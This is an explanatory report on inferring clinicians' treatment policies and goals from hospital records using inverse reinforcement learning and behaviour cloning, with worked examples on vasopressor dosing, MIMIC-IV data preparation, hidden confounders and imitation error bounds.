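# Inferring a human expert's policy and goals from recorded decisions

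## The problem and its basic concepts

Inferring an expert's policy and goals from recorded decisions means using a log of what the expert saw and did to work out the rule they followed (the policy), and then using that rule to work out what they were trying to achieve (the goals). Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Computer scientists took it up in 2000 and call their version inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Hospitals are a natural place to apply it because they keep long electronic records of treatment and cannot let an algorithm learn by experimenting on patients.

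The records don't include the expert's goal. An anaesthetic chart shows the pressure readings, the drug and the time of the injection, but not how the anaesthetist weighed a falling pressure against the drawbacks of treating it. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, faced this problem when they studied how intensive-care doctors take patients off ventilators. They had a hospital's criteria for removing the breathing tube, so they could list the components of the goal, such as a steady heart rate and adequate oxygen. But the seven weights that trade these components off against each other weren't recorded anywhere, so they had to estimate them from what the doctors did.

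Clinicians also disagree widely. *Inter-anesthesiologist Practice Variation in Vasopressor Administration for Intraoperative Hypotension* (George, Van Rompaey and Noel, 2026) covers 2,146 episodes of low blood pressure during planned surgery at one Belgian hospital, under the care of 20 anaesthetists. A vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) appeared in the record for 34.2% of the episodes. After adjustment for age, illnesses, type of surgery and other factors, the estimated probability of treatment ranged from 3.7% to 52.2% depending on the anaesthetist. Estimates for clinicians with few cases are imprecise, but the raw rates of the eight who had more than 150 episodes each still ranged from 14.4% to 55.0%.

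Unrecorded differences between patients might explain some of this, but they cannot explain the results of *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis* (2025), in which clinicians all read the same written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Fewer than 40% started antibiotics at the outset, and many recommended no fluids, although fluids were the group's main early treatment. Either the clinicians wanted different things for the patient, or some of them chose badly, or the options were nearly equal in merit.

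### States, actions, rewards and values

From here on, this report uses a small invented example. A patient has low blood pressure. A drug restores normal pressure with probability 0.7, and waiting does so with probability 0.3. Clinicians give the drug in 80% of cases. The example has one decision and one outcome, and it ignores anything that happens afterward.

The vocabulary for such problems comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The state, s, is the situation in which the clinician makes a decision, which here is low pressure. The action, a, is what the clinician does, either giving the drug or waiting. The transition probability, p(s′|s,a), is the chance that state s′ comes next after action a in state s. In this example, p(normal|low, drug) = 0.7 and p(normal|low, wait) = 0.3. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the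 next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. For a real patient, this holds only if the state is described in enough detail, and a medical record is an imperfect description.

A policy, π(a|s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy is the one the observed experts in fact followed, as estimated from the records; in the example it is π(drug|low) = 0.8 and π(wait|low) = 0.2. Nobody need have written it down or even be aware of it. (Economists, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, use "policy" for taxes and regulations, which makes their papers confusing to read alongside those of computer scientists.)

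The reward function, r(s,a), is a numerical score that represents the decision-maker's goals. In the example, the reward is 1 if blood pressure returns to normal and 0 if it stays low, minus a penalty c if the clinician gives the drug. The penalty covers the clinician's reasons for avoiding the drug, such as side effects and price, and may be zero. Averaged over outcomes, the reward is 0.7 − c for giving the drug and 0.3 for waiting, a difference of 0.4 − c. The chart does not record c, so the inverse problem in this example is to infer it from the clinician's decisions.

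Most treatment involves a run of decisions, and an action taken now changes the choices available later. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: with γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of the same reward today. The value of a state under a policy is the average discounted total of rewards from there onwards:

V_π(s) = E_π[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

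The value of an action adds its immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

An anaesthetist who treats low blood pressure to reduce the risk of kidney injury after the operation is comparing values of Q, because the immediate reward of a better reading is only part of the reason for treating. In the running example nothing follows the decision, so Q equals the immediate reward, which is 0.7 − c for the drug and 0.3 for waiting.

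### Softmax choice

A clinician who always took the action with the higher value would give the drug every time if c were below 0.4 and never if c were above it. Only an exact tie, at c = 0.4, leaves room for 80%, and at a tie any other percentage would fit just as well. Rawat and Rust describe this as the basic obstacle to inference: the optimal policy is generally deterministic, while real people in the same recorded situation do different things. So any method that reasons from conduct back to goals needs a behavioural model, an assumed link between a person's reward function and that person's choices. The most common one is softmax choice:

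π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ), summed over all available actions b

The number τ is the temperature. As it approaches zero the best action takes all the probability, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin toss. With two actions the formula reduces to a statement about the odds:

log[ π(drug|low) / π(wait|low) ] = (0.4 − c)/τ

Suppose the drug has no cost. The expert then chooses it in 98% of cases at a temperature of 0.1 and in 60% at a temperature of 1. The observed rate of 80% has log odds of log 4, or about 1.39, which requires a temperature of about 0.29.

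Economists arrive at this formula by supposing that the clinician does always take the best action, but that the value of each action includes a private component ε(a), which the clinician knows and the analyst does not. Let these components be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, common in the statistics of extremes) with scale τ. The probability that Q(s,a) + ε(a) comes out largest is then exactly the softmax expression. Computer scientists usually get there without hidden components. They suppose that the decision-maker gets a bonus for keeping choices spread out, and maximises

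Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + τ H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

H is the entropy of the policy, which is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when it picks every action with equal probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each action's probability to zero, with a multiplier η to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) − τ − η = 0. So π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), which is softmax again.

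Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the match extends to long sequences of decisions. With private components that average zero and an entropy bonus on the same scale, the two accounts imply the same values, policy and distribution of records, so no number of recorded states and actions is enough to distinguish them. Rawat and Rust find the economists' reading more natural, since it is hard to see why a person should care about entropy for its own sake. The difference matters for a patient because overruling the clinicians who waited may do harm if they had noticed something the chart omits, but probably helps if they were wavering for no reason.

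### Describing, predicting, imitating, advising

How accurate the inferred goals must be depends on their use. A hospital that only wants to describe its own practice can do so without inferring goals, as George and colleagues did when they estimated a treatment rate for each anaesthetist. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, also want to describe traits such as how aggressive or flexible a clinician seems, and they use simple models with a few parameters that doctors can understand. Such descriptions can be useful even if the model fails to predict many individual decisions, but not if the researchers misread the record. Anaesthetists at the Belgian hospital typed in each drug by hand, so George and colleagues described episodes as with or without a documented drug, rather than as treated or untreated.

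To forecast how many patients will get the drug next month, a model needs accurate probabilities that the patients who turn up will get it. Even if the goals it infers are absurd, the forecast doesn't suffer as long as conditions stay the same. Wrong goals become a problem when conditions change in a way the records don't cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past data contain almost nothing on how Danes would behave under a lower one. To find out, economists had to estimate what car buyers care about and then compute their choices under tax rates that nobody had tried.

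In imitation, a machine is meant to do what the expert does. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish copying the expert's actions from matching the expert's returns, meaning the total reward the expert collects. Behaviour cloning copies the actions by using ordinary supervised learning to predict them from situations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the classic result on matching returns. It treats the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features of the situation. Its algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert as judged by the expert's own reward, although Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm may never recover that reward. Imitation can therefore work even when the inferred goals are wrong, but it can do little to correct a poor expert's decisions. A faithful copy of the clinicians in the running example withholds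 the drug from one patient in five, whether or not the clinicians had a reason.

Advising clinicians, or acting in their place, is the most demanding use because the inferred goals then determine what happens to people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that inferring the true preferences is crucial for understanding what a person wants, but not fundamentally important for imitation. The goals are also hard to state. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that a score based on length of stay can reward sending patients home too early, and that a score based on adherence to treatment can fail to reflect whether the treatment helps. He argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible the action is, so a system that suggests hypotheses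 to researchers needs less evidence than one that controls a device.

Besides having the correct goals, an adviser must also know what the treatment does. In septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure), the sickest patients tend to get vasopressors soonest. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026) gives this as a plausible reason why observational studies of early treatment conflict. A related concern applies to OVISS, a model for deciding when to start the drug vasopressin. According to *ABC's of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians reading such studies, the model's apparent mortality benefit was larger than earlier evidence would suggest. In pooled trials of that class of drug, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which is compatible with no benefit.

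### Good imitation with the wrong goals

Suppose two analysts fit a softmax choice model to the same clinicians' decisions. One concludes that giving the drug carries no penalty and that the temperature is about 0.29. The other concludes that it carries a penalty of 0.2 and that the clinicians are less erratic, with a temperature of about 0.14. Both models predict that the clinicians give the drug in exactly 80% of cases, so more records of the same decision will not help to choose between them.

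Now the hospital switches to a weaker drug that restores normal pressure with probability 0.4, and any cost of giving the drug stays the same. Under the first model, the drug's value is still 0.1 higher than that of waiting, and clinicians would give it in about 59% of cases. Under the second, its value is 0.1 lower, and they would give it in a third of cases. An adviser built on the first model would recommend the weaker drug to every patient, while one built on the second would recommend it to none. At least one of these advisers would be working against what the clinicians want, even though its model fit the old data perfectly.

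A stranger reward, which scores each action by the logarithm of how often clinicians take it, fits equally well. The drug scores log 0.8 and waiting scores log 0.2, so with the temperature set to 1, softmax choice gives the drug exactly 80% of the time. The same construction works for any policy, and Rawat and Rust use it to show how little a perfect fit proves. This reward doesn't depend on blood pressure, and a model built on it would keep giving the drug in 80% of cases after the drug had stopped working.

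### Two research traditions

The economists' work on this problem begins with *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which engines to replace. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, and the action was to replace the engine or keep it. Rust had ten years of monthly records for 104 buses and knew that a replacement cost about $8,000 on average. He did not know how much Zurcher thought a breakdown cost in lost passenger goodwill, so he inferred running costs, including lost goodwill, from the timing of the replacements. In a footnote, Rust contrasts this "inverse" problem of inferring the objective from the decisions with the usual task of deriving the best replacement strategy from known costs.

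Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, restated the problem for machine learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They saw this as a way to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They also pointed out that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty that has occupied the field since.

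By Rawat and Rust's account, the two lines met around 2010, when Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a form of IRL from the principle of maximum entropy. Its central equation was one economists had been solving since the 1980s:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) · τ log Σ exp(Q(s′,b)/τ)

This is the earlier formula for Q, with a smoothed maximum over the next actions b in place of V(s′). The two fields still have different motives. Economists mostly want to know how people would respond to a change, as with the Danish car tax, while computer scientists mostly want a machine that behaves well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips to learn what Google Maps users want from a route, and it improved the match of the app's recommendations by 16 to 24%.

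Both traditions also assume that people choose well, or nearly so. For medical records, *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) states this as the assumption that clinicians decide close to optimally and that their behaviour reflects one coherent reward. Jarrett and colleagues designed their framework to relax this assumption by allowing for biased beliefs and limited attention to information, but Rawat and Rust still find relatively little work on inferring the goals of people who optimise imperfectly.

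## Turning medical records into decisions to learn from

Hospitals record time-stamped entries, such as lab results, nurses' readings and pump rates, but any method for inferring goals needs a list of states and actions. To produce that list, researchers have to decide which patients to include, how long a time step should be, which measurements make up the state, what counts as an action, and what to fill in where nobody took a measurement. Each choice can make clinicians appear to have a preference they never had or to have made a mistake they never made.

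Many of the studies use MIMIC-IV, a free database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 73,181 intensive-care stays between 2008 and 2019. *M3*, a paper on querying the database in ordinary language, reports about 94,458 stays in the current release. The database records the start time, end time and rate of each infusion. For each bedside measurement, it records when the measurement applied and when staff later validated it. But Johnson and colleagues describe routine clinical data in general as sporadic and noisy.

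### Choosing patients and a time step

Two papers use cohorts of patients with low blood pressure from this database. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,684 stays by patients aged 18 to 80 who spent at least 24 hours in intensive care and had a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or below. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) instead includes 4,488 patients selected by diagnosis code.

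Both filters bias the cohort. If a clinician gives a vasopressor at a pressure of 70, the patient may stay above 65 throughout and so never enter a cohort defined by that threshold. The cohort therefore overrepresents patients whose clinicians waited, and a model fitted to it will tend to make clinicians look more reluctant to treat than they are. The 24-hour minimum excludes people who died or recovered quickly. Hospital coders assign diagnosis codes for billing after reading the signed notes, so a patient can be in the cohort because of a diagnosis that nobody had made at the time of the early decisions.

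The next choice is the time step. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier sepsis studies, 11 of which used four-hour steps. They trace this convention to one influential paper from 2018. Forcing records into equal intervals is common well beyond sepsis. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found it in 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, and measured its effects using MIMIC-IV records of patients on insulin infusions.

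Suppose a nurse measures a high blood glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin at 10:20. With hourly steps, the recommended practice is to take the state from the hour before the action, so the state covers 9:00 to 10:00 and the action 10:00 to 11:00. The high reading is then treated as if it came after the action. The nurse appears to have given extra insulin to a patient with normal glucose, whose glucose then rose sharply. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70% of the paired readings and adjustments that shared an interval, and it became more common as the intervals got longer. A reward fitted to such data has to account for nurses who give insulin to people who don't need it. Taking the state and the action from the same hour avoids the reversal, but it includes readings from after the adjustment, so the effect of a dose can be mistaken for the reason for it.

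To measure the effect of this, Frost and colleagues trained policies on records from 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose treatment decisions came at irregular times. Every policy trained on four-hour data, including a behaviour clone, did worse than the simulated clinician it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. The gaps between decisions were random, whereas real staff check sicker patients more often, so the loss in performance could be larger or smaller in a hospital.

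Sun and Tang ran the same sepsis analysis with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. They scored how well a model predicted the clinicians' actions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.772, 0.805, 0.814 and 0.775 respectively, highest at four hours. The states and actions differ at each step length, so these scores are for four different tasks and are not evidence that clinicians decide every four hours.

 

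Very short steps cause a different problem by adding decisions that nobody made. For example, cutting a two-hour infusion into ten-minute steps turns one decision into twelve. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real gaps between decisions and using a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the Markov model in which steps can vary in length.

### States, actions and missing values

Benac and colleagues described each patient by the time and 14 clinical variables, including blood pressure, urine output, lactate and a coma score. Bovenzi and colleagues used similar measurements but sorted them into 200 clusters, because their method, maximum entropy IRL, needs a finite list of states. Clustering can make clinicians appear to disagree when they don't. For example, if every clinician treats patients with a blood pressure of 58 but not those at 66, and one cluster contains both groups,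 the data will contain different actions for the same state. Rare states can also distort the inferred reward, which tended to concentrate on implausible states until Bovenzi and colleagues removed extreme outliers and clusters with fewer than ten members.

The list of actions matters as much. Benac and colleagues have the clinician choose from four options each hour: no treatment, a vasopressor, a fluid bolus (fluid given quickly into a vein), or both. Bovenzi and colleagues also use four options for low blood pressure, but theirs are no treatment, vasopressors, a bolus of epinephrine, or both. Their list omits fluids, so a clinician who responds to low pressure with a litre of fluid appears to have done nothing.

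The length of the time step also affects how doses are recorded. Sun and Tang divide fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, from 0 to 4, which makes 25 combinations. Suppose a patient gets 500 ml of fluid in one hour and none for the next seven. With hourly steps, that is level 4 followed by seven zeros. With four-hour steps it is level 2 and then 0, and with one eight-hour step it is level 1. The vasopressor level, however, is the highest dose reached during the step, so a ten-minute peak sets the level for the full four or eight hours. Longer steps therefore make the same care look lighter on fluids and heavier on vasopressors, and a fitted reward may represent that difference as a clinician's preference.

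Analysts also have to check that a recorded treatment took place. The prescription table in MIMIC-IV lists what doctors ordered, while a separate table, based on barcode scans at the bedside, lists what patients received. The hospital introduced the scanning system between 2014 and 2016, so patients treated in earlier years would appear untreated in the second table.

To fill gaps in the records, Bovenzi and colleagues carried each patient's last measurement forward until the next one, and used a "normal" value recommended by physicians where there was no earlier measurement. But doctors often order a test because they are worried. A doctor who starts treatment while waiting for a first lactate result, because the patient looks grey and confused, will appear in the data to be treating someone with normal lactate. Carrying values forward has a similar effect when a patient gets worse between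 measurements, because the doctor reacts to a change that isn't in the state yet.

### When the clinician knew more than the record

MIMIC-IV often lacks information that the expert used, and better processing can't restore this hidden context. Laboratories typically report interim results of bacterial cultures to doctors, but the database keeps only the final interpretation, so a doctor who changes antibiotics after an interim result seems to have made a lucky guess. The database's only free-text notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports, and Johnson and colleagues removed the social history from the summaries to protect privacy.

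Benac and colleagues show the consequences with a simple example. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for patients with high blood pressure. Pressure is low in 25% of patients, and the doctors always check it and choose correctly. The dataset omits blood pressure, so all patients look alike, and the doctors choose B 75% of the time for no visible reason. Under softmax choice, the log odds of B are log 3, or about 1.10, so B's estimated value exceeds A's by 1.10 times the temperature. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the doctors prefer B and make a mistake in the quarter of cases where they choose A.

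To quantify this, suppose the right treatment always works and the wrong one never does. The doctors then succeed with every patient. An adviser that follows the inferred reward recommends B for everyone and succeeds with 75%. A behaviour clone copies the doctors more faithfully, giving B to a random 75% of patients and A to the rest, but it succeeds with only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%.

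More records of single decisions would not reveal whether the doctors were careless or well informed. Benac and colleagues say the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more. Repeated decisions about the same patient offer some evidence. If doctors chose A by independent slips, only 0.25⁴ of patients, or 0.4%, would get it four times in a row. If they chose it because of low pressure that persisted, 25% would. But the same runs would appear if a quarter of doctors always used A out of habit and each patient kept the same doctor.

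### Measuring how much context might be missing

Benac and colleagues assume that the clinicians chose nearly optimally, and ask how much the reward would have to change from patient to patient for the recorded actions to look nearly optimal. Their method, which they call minimum-perturbation IRL, has two phases.

The first phase fits an ordinary reward, r̄(x,a), which is the same for everyone and depends on the recorded state x and the action a. One neural network represents the reward and another estimates the action values Q. Training favours values that make the clinicians' actions likely under softmax choice. It also penalises values that don't fit the reward and the next recorded state. Without this penalty, Q could match the clinicians' choices without corresponding to any sensible reward.

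The second phase freezes that reward and gives each stay n an adjustment of its own:

r_n(x,a) = r̄(x,a) + Σ_k exp(−‖x − μ_k‖² / 2σ²) · z_n,k,a

The μ_k are reference points among the possible states, shared by all stays, and σ sets how far each point's influence reaches. The coefficient z_n,k,a raises or lowers the reward for action a in stay n when the patient's state is near point k. Training again fits the model to the clinicians' actions, but now with a penalty on the size of z, so adjustments appear only where they improve the match enough to outweigh the penalty. A second penalty keeps the values at z = 0 close to those of the first phase, so improvements have to come from the adjustments. The measure of possible missing context is the sum of the absolute values of z in each stay, averaged over stays.

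In the two-treatment example, at the temperature of 0.3 that Benac and colleagues use, the first phase puts B ahead by 0.33. Making A 95% likely for a patient with low pressure then takes an adjustment of 1.21 towards A, and making B 95% likely for a patient with high pressure takes 0.55 towards B. The average across patients is about 0.72. Aiming for 99% instead would raise that average to about 1.2, so the measure has no natural units and is useful only for comparing results obtained with the same settings.

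In simulations where Benac and colleagues controlled the hidden information, the adjustments were larger when more information was hidden. In one, a traveller moves to the middle of a square and then turns left or right according to a hidden variable. Ordinary IRL, which was given only the traveller's position, matched 67.9% of actions in the area where the paths split. The adjustments raised this to 99.6%, with an average size of 1.2. The size was 1.1 when one hidden variable controlled two turns and 2.7 when two independent variables controlled them, so it depended on the amount of hidden information rather than the number of unexplained turns. In a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, the size rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's state.

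The test on real data used the 1,684 MIMIC-IV stays, which contain about 100,000 recorded steps. The researchers ran it three times, each time showing the model different parts of the record.

| What the model saw | Accuracy with the shared reward | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
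| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The rise from 63.2% to 89.4% is less impressive than it looks. With 30 reference points and four actions, each stay has its own 120 coefficients, fitted to only about 60 decisions on average. The penalty keeps many coefficients near zero, but the fit would improve to some extent even if the clinicians had chosen at random. Benac and colleagues describe no test on held-out decisions, and they report a single run per setting without error bars. The table also shows that a model given only the time reached 90%, so we can learn very little about what is in the record from the final accuracy.

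The shrinking adjustment is better evidence. It fell from 13.66 to 5.63 when the model used all the measurements, which suggests that they capture much of what clinicians respond to. Adding weakly predictive measurements hardly changed it, so the drop isn't just a result of having more variables. The comparison is still rough, because the reference points are spread along one dimension when the model uses only time and across 15 when it uses all the variables.

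The method assumes that the clinicians were choosing well, so these results can't show that they were. It needs an adjustment for a doctor who errs, just as it does for a doctor with better information. The Belgian anaesthetists in the previous section differed widely in how often they treated low pressure, and this method would count such differences in habit as missing context. The simulations don't address this problem because they varied only what the model could see, not how well the expert chose. A score of 5.63 therefore indicates how much context could be missing if the clinicians were nearly optimal. That can still be useful. In the chemotherapy simulator, the adjustments were concentrated around the months in which the ordinary reward failed, and researchers could use a similar pattern in hospital data to decide which situations to ask clinicians about.

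### When imitation works despite hidden causes

A learner can sometimes match an expert's results without seeing everything the expert saw. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out when this is possible. In their example of imitation failing, a drone filming cars on a motorway records positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind uses to decide whether to accelerate. In their simplified model, the driver always succeeds, but a perfect clone of the recorded behaviour succeeds half the time.

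Behaviour cloning works if the learner sees every input the expert used and no hidden factor influences both the expert's choice and anything else that matters. When the learner sees less, success depends on whether the hidden information also affects the outcome. Imitation is possible if, after accounting for some set of recorded variables, the action and the outcome are connected only through the action's own effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when all one knows is which variables influence which. If it fails, the probabilities in the data may still make imitation possible.

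Suppose doctors choose between two equally good drugs according to which one is in the ward cupboard. The record doesn't include what was in the cupboard, so their choices look random, but a clone that picks at random gets the same results. In the two-treatment example, however, blood pressure determines both the doctors' choice and which treatment works, so the clone's success rate fell to 62.5%.

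*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to a series of decisions, which is closer to most hospital care. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to methods that infer a reward. In practice, it is hard to know what influences what. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that the causal structure these methods often require may not be available. For intensive care, somebody would have to draw a diagram that includes the unrecorded influences, and clinicians may not agree on it.

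Another approach uses the patient's history. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates information that only the expert saw from noise that neither the expert nor the learner could see. It uses earlier parts of the record as instruments, which are variables that help predict the current state but are unrelated to the hidden noise. The method outperformed existing causal imitation methods on simulated control tasks, which are quite different from hospital care.

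### Mistaking a consequence for a cause

A learner can also make mistakes when the state includes too much information. Staff often insert an arterial line, a thin tube that measures blood pressure continuously, when they start a vasopressor. If the state includes the line, a model can predict vasopressor use very well from its presence. The model may then advise against the drug for a new patient who has dangerously low blood pressure but no line yet. This is causal confusion, because the model has learned to rely on something that accompanies or follows the decision instead of what prompted it. Leaving out everything charted after the treatment began would remove this particular clue.

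Past treatment is harder to handle. It belongs in the state because a drug given an hour ago may still be working. Sun and Tang include earlier treatments in the history that their network summarises. But treatments tend to continue from one hour to the next. Take a 24-hour stay in which a vasopressor runs for 12 hours in the middle. After the first hour, a model that simply repeats the previous hour's action is right 21 times out of 23. It is wrong only when the clinicians start or stop the drug, the two times the treatment changes. Scoring the model separately on those hours would reveal this problem, which is hidden by its overall accuracy of 91%.

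## Fitting the policy directly

Behaviour cloning treats the record as a prediction problem. The analyst chooses a family of candidate policies, such as decision trees or neural networks, and a computer searches it for the policy that makes the clinicians' recorded actions most probable. It does so by maximising the log-likelihood:

Σ log π(a|s), summed over every recorded decision

Suppose clinicians gave the drug in 80 of 100 recorded decisions from the running example. If q is the policy's probability of giving the drug, the sum is 80 log q + 20 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.8. Minimising the number of wrong predictions instead would favour a policy that always gives the drug, because it matches 80% of the recorded actions, while a policy that gives the drug at random to 80% of patients matches 68% on average.

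The analyst doesn't need to know how patients respond to treatment. The probability of a whole recorded stay is the product of the policy's probabilities and the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so they don't affect which policy fits best.

### History and calibration

Clinicians remember a patient's earlier results, so the model needs them too. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) simulated a doctor who treats anyone with a positive test at any of the last three visits. Today's test alone cannot explain why this doctor treats some patients with negative results and not others. The same problem appeared when the paper tested models that predict antibiotic prescriptions in real intensive-care records. It scored each model by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen treated case above a randomly chosen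 untreated one. A decision tree that used only current measurements scored 0.50, the same as guessing. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, scored 0.67.

A few well-chosen summaries of the history can also be enough to predict an expert's decisions. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) used decision trees whose inputs were the latest measurements, the last treatment and its outcome, and simple aggregates of earlier history. For rheumatoid arthritis, these trees predicted treatment slightly better than a recurrent network given the full history.

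Besides a high AUROC, the model needs calibrated probabilities, which means that clinicians give the drug in about 80% of the cases where it predicts 80%. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged but would also halve the predicted number of treatments. Calibration matters even more when other calculations use the probabilities. If the model predicts 90% where the true rate is 80%, the log odds rise from 1.39 to 2.20, and a softmax analysis at a fixed temperature overstates the difference in value by 58%. Some off-policy evaluation methods divide by the product of these probabilities over a whole stay, so predicting 0.4 instead of 0.5 at each of six steps makes the result 3.8 times too large.

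A common check is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for treatment, 0 for none). Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

### Compounding error

Supervised learning assumes that new cases will resemble the training cases. A cloned policy breaks that assumption when it starts to act, because its actions affect which states come next. Suppose a clone is slow to start a vasopressor. The patient's blood pressure falls to a level that clinicians rarely allow, so the records contain few examples of what to do there, and the clone is more likely to make another mistake.

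Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, T is the number of steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the average over the states that the expert visits.

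In a 48-hour stay with hourly decisions and an error rate of 1%, the clone would average 0.48 hours of wrong treatment if mistakes had no effect on later hours. The bound allows 48² × 0.01, or about 23 hours. The average reaches that figure only if the mistakes come at the start. An error rate averaging 1% over 48 hours could mean a 48% chance of a mistake in the first hour and no new mistakes later. If a mistake in the first hour makes the whole stay bad, the expected number of bad hours is 0.48 × 48, or 23.04. If the risk is instead 1% in every hour until the first mistake, and every hour from then on is bad, 38% of stays go wrong and the average is about 10 bad hours. The total can never exceed the number of hours in the stay, so at this error rate the bound is uninformative for stays longer than 100 hours.

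These calculations assume that nobody can undo a mistake. Suppose instead that the expert could always correct a wrong action, so that each one adds at most u to the total cost. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches itself then adds at most uTε. With u = 2, this bound is 0.96 for the 48-hour stay.

Their algorithm for training such a policy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the current policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. A hospital can't let a half-trained policy treat patients to collect these answers. Clinicians could answer questions about simulated patients, but then the result would depend on the simulator.

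### When the horizon stops mattering

Fitting with the log-likelihood can avoid some of this growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that if the expert always takes the same action in the same state,

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is total reward rather than cost, R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded stays. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and the number of steps doesn't appear in it. For example, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 stays and a reward of 1 for survival, the clone's survival rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the expert's with 95% confidence, whether a stay has 48 steps or 480.

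The proof uses the probability ρ that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a stay. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same states, so ρ is the same whichever of them is treating the patient, and the expert's records are enough to estimate it. The loss in a stay with a disagreement is at most R, so the expected loss is at most Rρ. Maximising the log-likelihood fits the probability of the whole stay, which makes ρ shrink in proportion to 1/n, however long the stays are.

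Foster and colleagues show that making ρ small takes fewer records than earlier analyses suggested. A 1% hourly error rate can still be harmful. Over 48 hours, ρ could be 48%, and with a reward of up to 1 per hour, the loss could be 23.

The result holds only if the candidate policies include the expert's actual policy and the same rule, or at least the same parameters, applies throughout the stay. Fitting a separate rule for each hour brings back the dependence on the length of the stay. The total reward must also stay bounded as stays get longer.

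Experts whose decisions vary, as clinicians' nearly always seem to in medical records, are harder to clone. The error then generally shrinks with the square root of the number of stays, so halving it takes four times as many. If rewards accrue every hour, the number of stays needed can grow with the square of the horizon, and Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general. Fewer stays are needed if the experts vary only between options of similar value.

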